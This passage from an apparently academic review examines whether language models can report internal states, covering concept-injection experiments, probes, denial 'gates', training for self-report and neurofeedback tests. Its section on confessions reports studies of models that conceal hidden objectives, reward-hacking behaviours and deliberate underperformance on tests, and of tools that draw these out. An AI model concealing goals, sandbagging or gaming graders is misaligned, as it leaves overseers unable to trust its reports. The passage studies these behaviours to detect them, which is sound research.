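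Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier injection leaves traces in the stored activations, which could make the right word more likely without the model recognising anything. This objection doesn't defeat the claim in *Latent Introspection*, which is only that the planted representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer. That would still show that the report isn't confabulation, since it depends on the state it describes.

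None of this settles what Claude does. A discussion under *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* notes that running the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive, but only Anthropic can do that.

### Denials that mention the concept

In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and Claude answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This could be seen as a small avowal gap, because the model denies a state that its own words reveal. The psychoanalysts Lockie describes would treat such a slip as a clue to something unconscious.

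The resemblance is limited, because the model has no belief about the ocean to hide. Its denial is a false statement about its own processing, and the second sentence doesn't contradict that denial because it isn't about injections. The word "ocean" also doesn't show that the model is using the concept in its reasoning. The vector was active while the model wrote, and may have only made that word more likely. Ellen, by contrast, avoids her teacher because of what the teacher would tell her.

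In another trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", and said this was odd. It then correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model may have learned about the concept from its own slip. A person can also discover a belief from a slip and correctly attribute it to themselves by inference. The model reversed its denial without being asked a further question, which shows that a first denial is poor evidence of inaccessibility.

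Lederman and Mahowald examined trials that ended in denials by applying each model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its middle layers. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but it fell back near the final layer. Injection tended to lower the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is no, so the increase wasn't a general drift towards "yes".

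A ratio that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is still tiny, and a "yes" in a middle layer isn't a report. But the result suggests that the model sometimes denies a state because later layers override an earlier signal of it. The model might be able to report such a state under other prompts or after training.

### Treating a planted state as one's own

In the prefill experiment, Lindsey shows Claude a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but fills in Claude's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asks whether Claude meant to say that word or said it by accident, without asking it to look for anything foreign. Claude normally replies that it was an accident.

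Next, he injects the bread vector while the model reads the original sentence, before the filled-in answer. Claude then accepts "bread" as its own choice more often, and sometimes invents a reason why the sentence brought bread to mind. Injecting a different concept, to control for the mere presence of an intervention, doesn't have this effect, and neither does injecting "bread" only after the filled-in answer. The model therefore seems to compare the word with an earlier state, roughly what it was about to say, instead of working out again whether the word fits the sentence.

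This experiment is good evidence that a report about a past intention can depend on the model's own activations. The planted state doesn't have to feel strange, and the model has to do more than repeat the concept word to answer. The experiment also shows how one answer can mix a grounded report with confabulation, since "I meant to say it" depends on the planted state but the explanation that follows may not.

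The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that different mechanisms support the two abilities. If so, a model could report one kind of state but not another, and success with planted nouns or intentions would be weak evidence that it can report a truth representation.

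### From planted nouns to contrary beliefs

"Bread" is neither true nor false, so a model can report having a thought about bread but can't avow bread. The detection experiments therefore test self-attribution at most. In the Chicago case, the contrary belief is that Chicago is not in Canada, which a model could assert.

The injected nouns are also unrelated to the context, as when "bread" is injected during a conversation about neural networks. Lindsey suggests that the model may notice injections by comparing its activations with those expected in that context. A representation of "Chicago is in Canada" as false would not stand out in this comparison, because a model should represent a false sentence as false. A model could therefore detect every out-of-place concept this way without detecting any of its naturally occurring beliefs.

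The size of an injection also matters. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that process images and measures the strength of each injection relative to the activations already present, so a strength of 0.2 adds a vector 20% as long as the original. Without this adjustment, the same nominal strength would produce injections of very different sizes at different layers, because the concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. Researchers choose strengths that produce detections, but the difference between a true and a false sentence in ordinary processing may be smaller.

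These differences make planted concepts easier to notice than natural beliefs. But a model can avow a natural belief just by thinking about the belief's subject, as people do in Evans's example, whereas thinking about bread would never reveal that a researcher has just injected the concept of bread.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes a different approach and examines which of their *own* representations Claude models can talk about. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, most directly makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens revealed words for things the model hadn't said, such as a bug in code it was reading.

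Only a few of these directions were strongly active at any time, and most of the model's representations lay outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its representations, but that it does much more processing it can't report.

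This suggests that language models have many inaccessible representations, but it counts against those representations being unconscious beliefs, which have to be available for many purposes other than report. If the representations a model can report are also the ones it can reason with flexibly, those it can't report will mostly resemble Stich's rules of grammar. The finding allows exceptions, partly because the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It might detect "Canada" or "false" but not the judgement that a particular sentence is false.

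### Planting a truth value

No one seems to have published an experiment that injects the judgement "this statement is false" into a model and then tests whether the model can report it. Lindsey leaves representations of propositions to future work. Marks and Tegmark steered models along a truth direction but measured only whether their answers changed. The closest result is in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026), where models mistook an injected topic for what the user had asked about and defended the error.

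An experiment could start with a true sentence, "The city of Chicago is in the United States". The researcher would add the vector from the average true statement to the average false one only while the model reads this sentence, stopping before the questions begin, as in *Latent Introspection*. The researcher would then ask whether the sentence is true, whether the model detects any internal representation of it as false, and whether an American flying from Boston to Chicago needs a passport, and would interpret the three answers together rather than separately.

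| Says the sentence is true | Reports a "false" state | Passport answer changes | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Yes | The model has a new belief and avows it |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Correct self-attribution without avowal |
| Yes | No | Yes | A candidate for an inaccessible belief |
| Yes | No | No | The injection was too weak, or the model doesn't use this direction |

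The third row would be interesting, but the researcher would have to vary the questions before calling the state inaccessible. They would also need to test other consequences of the sentence, because a change in one answer about passports could be a side effect of the injection.

A vector for falsehood is more closely related to the words "yes" and "no" than a vector for bread is, so injecting it may push the model towards answering "no" to any yes-or-no question. If asked whether it detects a "false" state, the model might then deny it *because* of the injection, and a researcher could mistake this for an avowal gap. Researchers can address this by using arbitrary labels, such as "red" for yes and "blue" for no, and swapping them between trials. They can also show the model ten true sentences, inject "false" into one, and ask which one it represents differently from the rest.

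Picking out the right sentence would show only that the model had detected a disturbance. To show that it can report the content, the researcher would have to inject other vectors of the same length, including random ones and one that runs from false to true. The model would have to report "false" for the original vector and not for the others. The researcher would also have to test vectors for likely and unlikely text, since Marks and Tegmark found that a vector for likely text can affect judgements of truth.

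The strength of the injection should match the differences that occur naturally between the model's states. In the two-number model from the beginning, subtracting (2, 2) from the state for a typical true statement gives the same probe reading as a typical false one. Subtracting (8, 8) would lower the reading further but create a state the model never enters by itself.

If a model could report planted truth values under these conditions, they could serve as the positive control that the Chicago case needs. The researcher would then ask the model the same question about a sentence that it calls true but the probe naturally reads as "false". With the control in place, a failure to report the "false" value would be stronger evidence that the value is inaccessible to self-report. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a planted "false" conflicts with all the model's other information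 about Chicago, which may make it easier to detect. Planting it on sentences about invented towns, about which the model has no information, would make the control fairer.

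## Reports that appear after better prompts, fewer refusals or training

A model's failure to report a state is evidence that the state is inaccessible only if the prompt was good and nothing kept the model from answering. A model can almost always deny a state that researchers planted in it, then often report that state after they change the prompt or the training.

### Better prompts

*Latent Introspection* tests whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect an injected thought after the injection has stopped. The user first explains that a researcher may inject a thought, and the researchers add a concept vector to the middle third of the layers while the model reads this. They then remove the vector, and the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. To answer, the model has to rely on the activations it stored for the earlier text. The researchers begin the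 reply with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next word is "yes".

With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model's earlier states can influence its later ones, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

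The document made Qwen readier to say "yes" in general, and it also made the answer depend much more on the injection. Without the document, the injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by about 0.4 logits, from −6.2 to −5.8. With the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, an increase of about 4.4 logits. If the document had only shifted every answer towards "yes", the injection would still have added 0.4 logits, and the probability would have risen to only about 1.2%. The figures are rough because the percentages are averages over nine concepts, but the increase is clearly much larger than 0.4 logits.

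The prompt didn't have to be accurate to help. When the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights, the same document raised accuracy to 84%, compared with 70% for the true description. (Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.) With a vague question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", accuracy was 68% without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so no single wording is a fair test for every model.

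The vague question may also be easier for the wrong reason, because lingering traces of the concept could make it prominent without the model detecting any change.

Qwen's weights were the same throughout, and the document didn't reveal which concept the researchers had injected. The injected state was therefore accessible even when Qwen didn't report it. Qwen answered yes to the plain question about three times in a thousand, so someone who asked only that question might easily have concluded that the state was inaccessible.

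### Default denials

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the "no" answer in Gemma3-27B, a Google model, to two groups of features, which are components of the model's processing that researchers can measure separately. "Evidence carriers", concentrated in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. "Gates", in later layers, push the answer towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

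When the researchers set the gates back to their no-injection levels during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also began Gemma's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so that the model only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates then lowered correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Much of the information about the concept was still available to the model when the gates blocked the report.

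Gemma's gates push hardest towards "no" when there is nothing to report, so its denials look like a default that the evidence sometimes fails to overcome. Lockie thinks Sam's denial, by contrast, depends on what Sam knows about the affair.

Gemma's detection rate depends on the concept. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, and Gemma detected the concept 38% of the time on average. But it detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It reported garlic on every trial and silk on none. Gemma's failure to report silk in 100 trials may therefore show only that this question doesn't work for silk.

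*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026), in which three smaller models had to locate an injection among ten positions, found a similar division among attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model names a position or answers "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names.

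The researchers separated the two roles by mixing activations from different runs. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3–5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still supplied a position.

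This is an example of internal information that fails to reach the answer. Baghramian and Nicholson wondered what could maintain a barrier between accessible and inaccessible beliefs. Gate heads show that a small part of a network can at least regulate reports of injections, but nobody has shown that they also regulate reports of beliefs.

The study also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. The changes inside the gate heads were only 4–22% larger for the well-located concepts, but they were much better matched to what the heads respond to, by a factor of up to 3.85 on one measure. So a state could be strong enough for a probe to read easily and still be hard for the model to report.

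### Fewer refusals

Companies often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this could suppress true reports as well as false ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by weakening Gemma's general tendency to refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

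Gemma reported detections more often after the change. Four other models also improved, some of them much less. Gemma did not get better at identifying what it had detected. It named the concept in about 43% of its detections before the change (4.6 out of 10.8) and in about 38% afterwards.

A second experiment suggests that denial is the cause. The researchers further trained models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the other denied it. True detections generally increased, while false ones stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional increased both true and false detections, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. Lindsey had noticed something similar in older Claude models. Some were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

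These states count as withheld under the definition used so far, because the model could report them once a pressure was gone. But the earlier denials weren't necessarily lies. A person who answers "fine" to "How are you?" may be answering out of habit, without considering the question. Gemma's default "no" could be similar, in which case Gemma was neither hiding its states nor unable to report them.

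### Confessions

The evidence for withholding is clearer when the model has been given a secret. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers gave models hidden objectives in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The models almost never revealed these objectives when questioned. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes, the models admitted nearly all of the hidden objectives, even when instructed not to.

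Training a model to admit mistakes about history can't teach it what its secret objective is. The model could already read the objective in its prompt, so the training must have removed an obstacle to stating it. Hidden objectives like this are therefore a good positive control for withholding, but a poor model of unconscious beliefs, which aren't written anywhere the believer can read them.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied behaviour that models had learned in training and that no prompt describes. They made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, to make each variant describe its own habit. They also attached it to the 56 models in AuditBench, an existing benchmark of models that have learned to hide concerning behaviours,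 and 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

Another of Shenoy and colleagues' test models had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of an automated grader. It reported 2 of them without the add-on and 16 with it, but never reported their shared objective, which was to get high scores from the grader. That objective might be inaccessible to self-report. But the add-on had been trained to describe only one behaviour per model, and the model may have learned the behaviours without representing the objective.

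The add-on also produced false confessions. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests confessed to some such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers. Comparable models that did not deliberately underperform confessed in 15.8% of theirs. If a model is equally likely to belong to either group, one confession raises the probability that it deliberately underperforms from 50% to only about 68%.

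### Training models to describe themselves

Training can also improve a model's reports about things it was never taught to hide. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between flats. Random weights from −100 to 100 determined how much each decision-maker cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices by each decision-maker but not the weights.

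The models learned to choose as these characters would, and Plunkett and colleagues used new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. When asked about these weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated with the estimates at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' answers barely correlated with the estimates (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

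Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This second result is more relevant to beliefs that a model already has, but it is easier to explain without introspection, because another model might guess those ordinary preferences equally well. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Learning a preference may itself dispose a model to describe that preference correctly.

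*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) shows that training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect and name injected concepts. An early version of the work used DeepSeek 7B, a small model, and added each concept vector only at the last token of the prompt. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections. After training on 40 concepts, it detected 95% of 20 new ones and named 85% at the best injection strength, with no false positives in 60 control trials.

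A later version tested seven models on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, raised its detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts. This version used weaker injections, and DeepSeek 7B reached only 50.0% detection, so the early result depended on its setup.

The trained skill was also narrow. In Gemma 2 9B, detection stayed high for vectors from other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but fell close to zero for vectors that pointed elsewhere. Nothing suggests that a model trained to recognise this one family of disturbances could also report a contrary belief about Chicago.

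In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested reports about more than planted states. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen got the whole answer right 8.9% of the time. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it did so 83.4% of the time on new questions. Untrained models can therefore be very poor at reporting what influenced them, even when a modest amount of training makes them good at it.

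### Was the access there before?

Suppose a model calls the Chicago sentence true in response to every question anyone tries, while the probe reads "false". Researchers then train the model to report its representations of other sentences, and afterwards it reports that it represents the Chicago sentence as false. Perhaps the model could always have reported this but denied it by default. Perhaps it already had the representation, but only training connected that representation to its reports. Or perhaps training created the representation.

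A patient who says after a year of therapy that she resents her brother raises the same puzzle. She may have known and kept quiet, she may have discovered it, or her therapist may have talked her into it. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that many mental processes go unreported only because people aren't attending to them, much as viewers busy with a task can miss a gorilla walking through a scene. Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, thought this was true of automatic thoughts, and found that his patients noticed them once he directed their attention to them. Morris points out that therapists often assume inattention is the reason such processes go unreported, but that researchers have hardly tested it.

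Changing a prompt is like directing a patient's attention, since both can bring out a report without first building a new ability. Fine-tuning is more like a year of therapy, which might either bring out a report the patient could already make or build the ability to make it. If fine-tuning had to build the ability, the model's belief could have been unconscious until then, because Audi's account allows an unconscious belief to become reportable with outside help.

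A model that correctly reports states absent from its training data can't be repeating what researchers taught it, just as a patient who accurately describes a childhood quarrel unknown to the therapist can't have gotten it from the therapist. The models trained by Plunkett and colleagues and by Fonseca Rivera and Africa make such reports. But these reports can't show that the models had access to their states before training. A probe trained on some sentences also works on others, though it had no access to anything before its training. A model could likewise learn a new way of reading its states and apply it to cases it hasn't seen.

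If a second model, trained on the same examples, learns to report a model's states as well as that model does, the reports may rest on general knowledge. On the hint task, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen's answers, scored 58.1%, well below Qwen's 83.4%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions a contrasting result in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

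After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing what activates a feature in itself. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same task and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, so having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute a model's advantage in explaining itself to architecture, because a model works in its own format while others have to translate. Their objection is weaker for the hint task, where both models read ordinary text, but Qwen could have an advantage there just because it tends to answer questions as Qwen does. Neither advantage shows that the access existed before training.

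The Chicago sentence is a bad choice for this test, because any competent model could guess from Chicago's location that the first model represents the sentence as false. Researchers would need sentences on which the first model's probe readings differ from both the truth and other models' readings.

Researchers can fit a probe before training and apply it again afterwards. If it gives the Chicago sentence 11% both times, training probably changed the report but not the representation. If it gives 60% before and 11% after, training may have created the state that the model now reports. The probe also has to keep working on sentences unrelated to the training, since fine-tuning can shift representations and make an old probe unreliable. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to explain the original, which stays fixed, but the copy is then not quite the same model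 as the one it explains.

All three tests can rule out that training supplied the content, but they are weaker at showing whether the model already had access to it. The size of the change needed to produce the reports helps with that question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations, in the same way on every trial, raised detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. A constant vector can't contain information about which concept is present on a given trial, so that information must already have been in Gemma, along with most of what it needed to report it. The paper concludes that the vector mainly amplifies existing components.

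Those components came from training too. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected, and the main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies from several stages, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without appeared only with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. So one stage of training can create the access that a report depends on, a habit of denial learned later can hide it, and a small change can then reveal it.

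Fine-tuning for detection is harder to classify. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that an injected vector already affects the last layers of the original Gemma 2 9B in a predictable way, but that this effect doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. They infer that training redirects an existing computation towards the report. If the connection to the report is new, the access is new too, even if the rest of the computation existed before training. But the original models were tested with only a handful of prompts, and *Latent Introspection* got much better results from a close relative of Qwen 2.5 32B with a document alone. Some reports that seem to show new access may therefore have been obtainable with a better prompt.

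Even successful training might produce only self-attribution, in which the model, like Moran's patient, reports the "false" representation but cannot avow the belief. To test for avowal, researchers would have to ask the model whether Chicago is in Canada. If it now said no, they would need the earlier probe readings, and evidence that it had relied on the "false" representation before the training, to argue that it was avowing an old belief and not one that the training had given it.

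## Neurofeedback tests of whether models can report their belief states

A model may have some access to a state and still lack a good way to describe it. Neurofeedback tasks avoid this problem by giving the model a simple code, such as 0 and 1, and letting it learn from examples which number matches which of its states. The method comes from experiments on people. For example, someone who fears spiders looks at pictures of them while a scanner measures brain activity. A computer turns the measurements into a fear score, which the person tries to lower using whatever mental strategy works.

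### Learning labels for one's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback to language models. They gave the model many short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each followed by a 0 or a 1, and then asked it to label a new one. They told the model that the label scored "the activation of your brain", but not how the score was calculated.

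To compute a label, the researchers average the model's activations at one layer over the tokens of the sentence, which gives a vector *a*. They choose a direction *w* and calculate *w*·*a*. The label is 1 if the result is above the median for all the sentences, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a model has only two activations per token. If *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (2, 1), the result is 2, so with a median of 1.5 the label is 1.

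One of the directions came from a logistic probe that separates moral from immoral behaviour. The others were *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least. Most of them have no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B reported the morality direction best, the early components less well, and the later ones worse still. It did much worse on every direction than a classifier that received all the activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what they compute.

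Singh and colleagues found that the task may not require any monitoring. A model will get most of the morality labels right if it simply judges whether the behaviour in each sentence is moral. To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but it still gives every sentence a definite label that depends on the model's activations. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. For the principal components, they trained probes on the vectors for individual words, before the model processes them in context. These probes predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better.

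The directions that Llama could report may therefore be only those a reader could guess from the text. Its failure to report other directions doesn't show that it has unconscious beliefs. A person can't report the combined activity of 200 randomly chosen neurons, but that total need not correspond to anything they believe.

### Measuring Paris against New York

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of whether models can report their beliefs. It examines states that compete to determine an answer. In the main example, the prompt says that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before answering, and representations of both Paris and New York may appear as it reasons.

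The researchers test whether a token's activation vector at one layer encodes Paris by copying it into a separate run of the same model. They paste it in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and let the model continue. They try this at several layers for each vector, and count the vector as encoding Paris if any of the continuations mentions Paris.

*Belief Dominance* (BD) is the share of vectors that encode a given belief:

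BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| × *L*)) × Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(*h*_iℓ, *b*).

Here *g* is the reasoning, |*g*| is its length in tokens, *L* is the number of layers, and *h*_iℓ is the vector for token *i* at layer ℓ. The function ψ is 1 if the vector encodes belief *b* and 0 if it doesn't. For example, two tokens and five layers give ten vectors. If six encode Paris and two encode New York, Paris scores 0.6 and New York 0.2, a difference of 0.4.

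The scores respond sensibly to the prompt. In Gemma-3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the right answer when the prompt contained only the question. It was 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in passing, as in "New York is a city", and −0.35 when the prompt asserted the wrong answer. The difference favoured the false claim more when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia (−0.40) than when it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post (−0.22). The difference predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 72.8% for counting how often each candidate appeared in the written reasoning.

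### Whether these states guide the answer

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues next steered the models towards the answer the models had not chosen. If a model had answered "Paris", they took a vector that encoded New York from its reasoning and added it at regular intervals while the model reasoned again. They stopped adding it before the model gave its final answer. They also ran the experiment on sentences where the model has to say who or what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Steering succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases across Gemma and Llama-3.3 70B on the two tasks.

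Steering counts as successful if the gap between the logits for the two answers moves in the intended direction, even if the answer stays the same. This would happen about half the time by chance. If the logit for "Paris" starts out 4 higher than the one for "New York" and ends up 3 higher, the steering has succeeded, but the model still prefers Paris by 95% to 5%. With slightly stronger steering, the final answer changed in 28% of cases. It changed in 19% when the researchers made the model repeat its original reasoning word for word, so the effect doesn't depend on the model reasoning its way to the new answer. Random noise changed 4.6% of answers, and vectors unrelated to either belief changed 6.5%.

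These results are evidence of use, in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, but only for one kind of output. A vector for New York could make the model more likely to output "New York" without giving it any view about France. A belief that New York is the capital of France should also affect where the model thinks the French parliament sits, much as a belief about Chicago should affect the passport answer.

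### Labels for belief dominance

For the neurofeedback task, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the BD scores into three groups and labelled them 1 (low), 2 (middle) and 3 (high). They showed each model 30 labelled questions, ten from each group, and asked it to label 810 others. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the same labels could be predicted from the names in the question. They trained probes on only two word vectors from each prompt, such as those for "France" and "New York". The table compares the models' accuracy with the probes'.

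| Model | Dominance of the right answer (model / probe) | Dominance of the suggested answer (model / probe) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| Gemma | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.50 |

The names alone are therefore enough to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains this, because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably and are harder to talk out of them. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which had 450 training questions while the models had 30 examples. It shows that a model could do this well without access to its own states, but not that these models did.

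Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because the three labels were not equally common in the test questions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, so a model that just repeats the most common label scores poorly. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46, and a program that always gives the most common label scored 0.17 to 0.24. If that label applies to a share *p* of the questions, the program's score is 2*p* / (3(1 + *p*)). A score of 0.24 means that *p* is about 0.56, so the program would have been right 56% of the time on at least one set of labels, which is higher than either model's accuracy on any set. The models learned something about all three labels, but the raw accuracies make their performance look better than it was.

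Another problem is that the labels describe reasoning the model wrote in an earlier run, whereas in the neurofeedback task it gives a label straight after reading the question. It is therefore predicting how strongly New York would figure in its reasoning, not reporting on reasoning it has just done. Because the BD scores track the answer so closely, predicting its own answer would help the model a lot. If it predicts that it will answer "New York", it can guess that the label for New York is 3.

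Two further results are harder to explain by the text alone. In one, Gemma and Llama each predicted its own labels and the other's. The researchers used 356 of 1,000 cases, in which Gemma's scores were above 0.5 in absolute value and Llama's were not. Both models predicted their own labels better than the other's. Something specific to each model evidently helped, though that could be a good sense of which answers the model tends to give.

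In the other, the researchers injected a vector that encoded the suggested answer while the model read the question. The text stayed the same, but Gemma labeled that answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and "low" 20% of the time, down from 54%. In Llama, "high" labels rose from 7% to 24%. An unrelated vector of the same size moved the average label by only 0.09, while the relevant one moved it by 0.52. This is good evidence that the labels depend on the model's internal state, a property Lindsey calls grounding.

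It is weaker evidence that the model monitors that state. Suppose Gemma learned from the examples that a more prominent false claim gets a higher label. Injecting "New York" would then raise the label by making the claim more prominent, much as printing it in bold might. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that such ordinary processing could explain the shift. They also note that they chose the vector because they had detected New York in it with their own measure, so the intervention and the labels aren't independent.

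They also looked for monitoring in ordinary behaviour, using cases where Llama strongly encoded both answers at once. When they told Llama to trust the user over its own knowledge, it adopted the user's false claim in 39% of cases with little conflict and 53% of those with a lot. When they told it to trust itself, the rates were 11% with little conflict and 7% with a lot. They then increased the conflict by injecting both beliefs into runs where Llama had given the right answer. This changed 10.3% of the answers when the instruction favoured the user and 1.4% when it favoured the model. They suggest that Llama detects the conflict and falls back on its instructions. But a model told to trust the user may already be closer to giving the user's answer, in which case the same injection would change its answer more often even if nothing in the model tracked conflict.

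### What a correct label would show

Belief Dominance counts a belief only if the model puts it into words when researchers paste in the vector. A state that can't be expressed in words scores zero, so the measure may miss the states most likely to be inaccessible. However, pasting in the vector could bring out a state that the model would never mention in reply to a question.

The measure also doesn't require the model to take anything to be true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, so New York gets a high score if it features heavily in the reasoning, even if the model rejects it. In 64% of the cases where models resisted the false claim and answered correctly, they had still strongly encoded the false answer during the reasoning. An avowal-gap account requires a state with the content "New York is not the capital of France",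 and a representation of New York doesn't have that content.

Giving a label is very different from avowing a belief. A model that outputs "3" hasn't committed itself to any claim about France. It also hasn't clearly attributed a belief to itself, since nobody has told it that the numbers are related to beliefs. Similarly, a person could learn to press a button whenever their pulse goes above 100 without knowing that the button has anything to do with their heart. Moran's patient, by contrast, can say what she believes.

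Labels have the advantage of allowing a sensitive test of the kind Shanks and St John recommend, because a model might be able to label a state that it can't describe. Correct labels would show that information about the state can reach the output. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have worked out what the labels mean.

Singh and colleagues raise a more demanding objection. On the view of introspection they consider, a report is introspective only if it comes from a second-order representation, one that is about another of the model's states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports could be very reliable even though nothing in the system would represent its activations as activations. The evidence would be better if the model also used the signal as information about its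 own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that they haven't demonstrated a second-order mechanism.

This objection matters for self-attribution much more than for avowal, which doesn't require a model to represent its own states.

### Changing a state instead of reporting it

In human neurofeedback, people try to change the score as well as learn what it means. Li, Xiong and colleagues also tested whether models could change the score, by asking them to produce a sentence that would get a particular label. Models could do it, but this can be easy if, for example, the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, because the model can write another sentence about kindness.

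Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues ruled this out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (September 2026). They told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score shown after each turn. Depending on the session, the score was a probe's output, the reverse of that output, or a random number. A model that could control the state should have raised the probe's output in the first case and lowered it in the second. The researchers also asked the models directly about the sentence, for example whether it was true or false.

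The tests made 120 comparisons across models, layers, sentence types and both measures. In 45 of them the effect was statistically significant and in the right direction, but it was always small. For true and false statements, 8 of 40 comparisons showed such an effect, and only 4 did when the prompt explained that the score came from a probe on the model's activations. Six of the eight effects were in the probe's output and two were in the model's answers. Both measures moved in the rewarded direction in only one setting, about a quarter of the way through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

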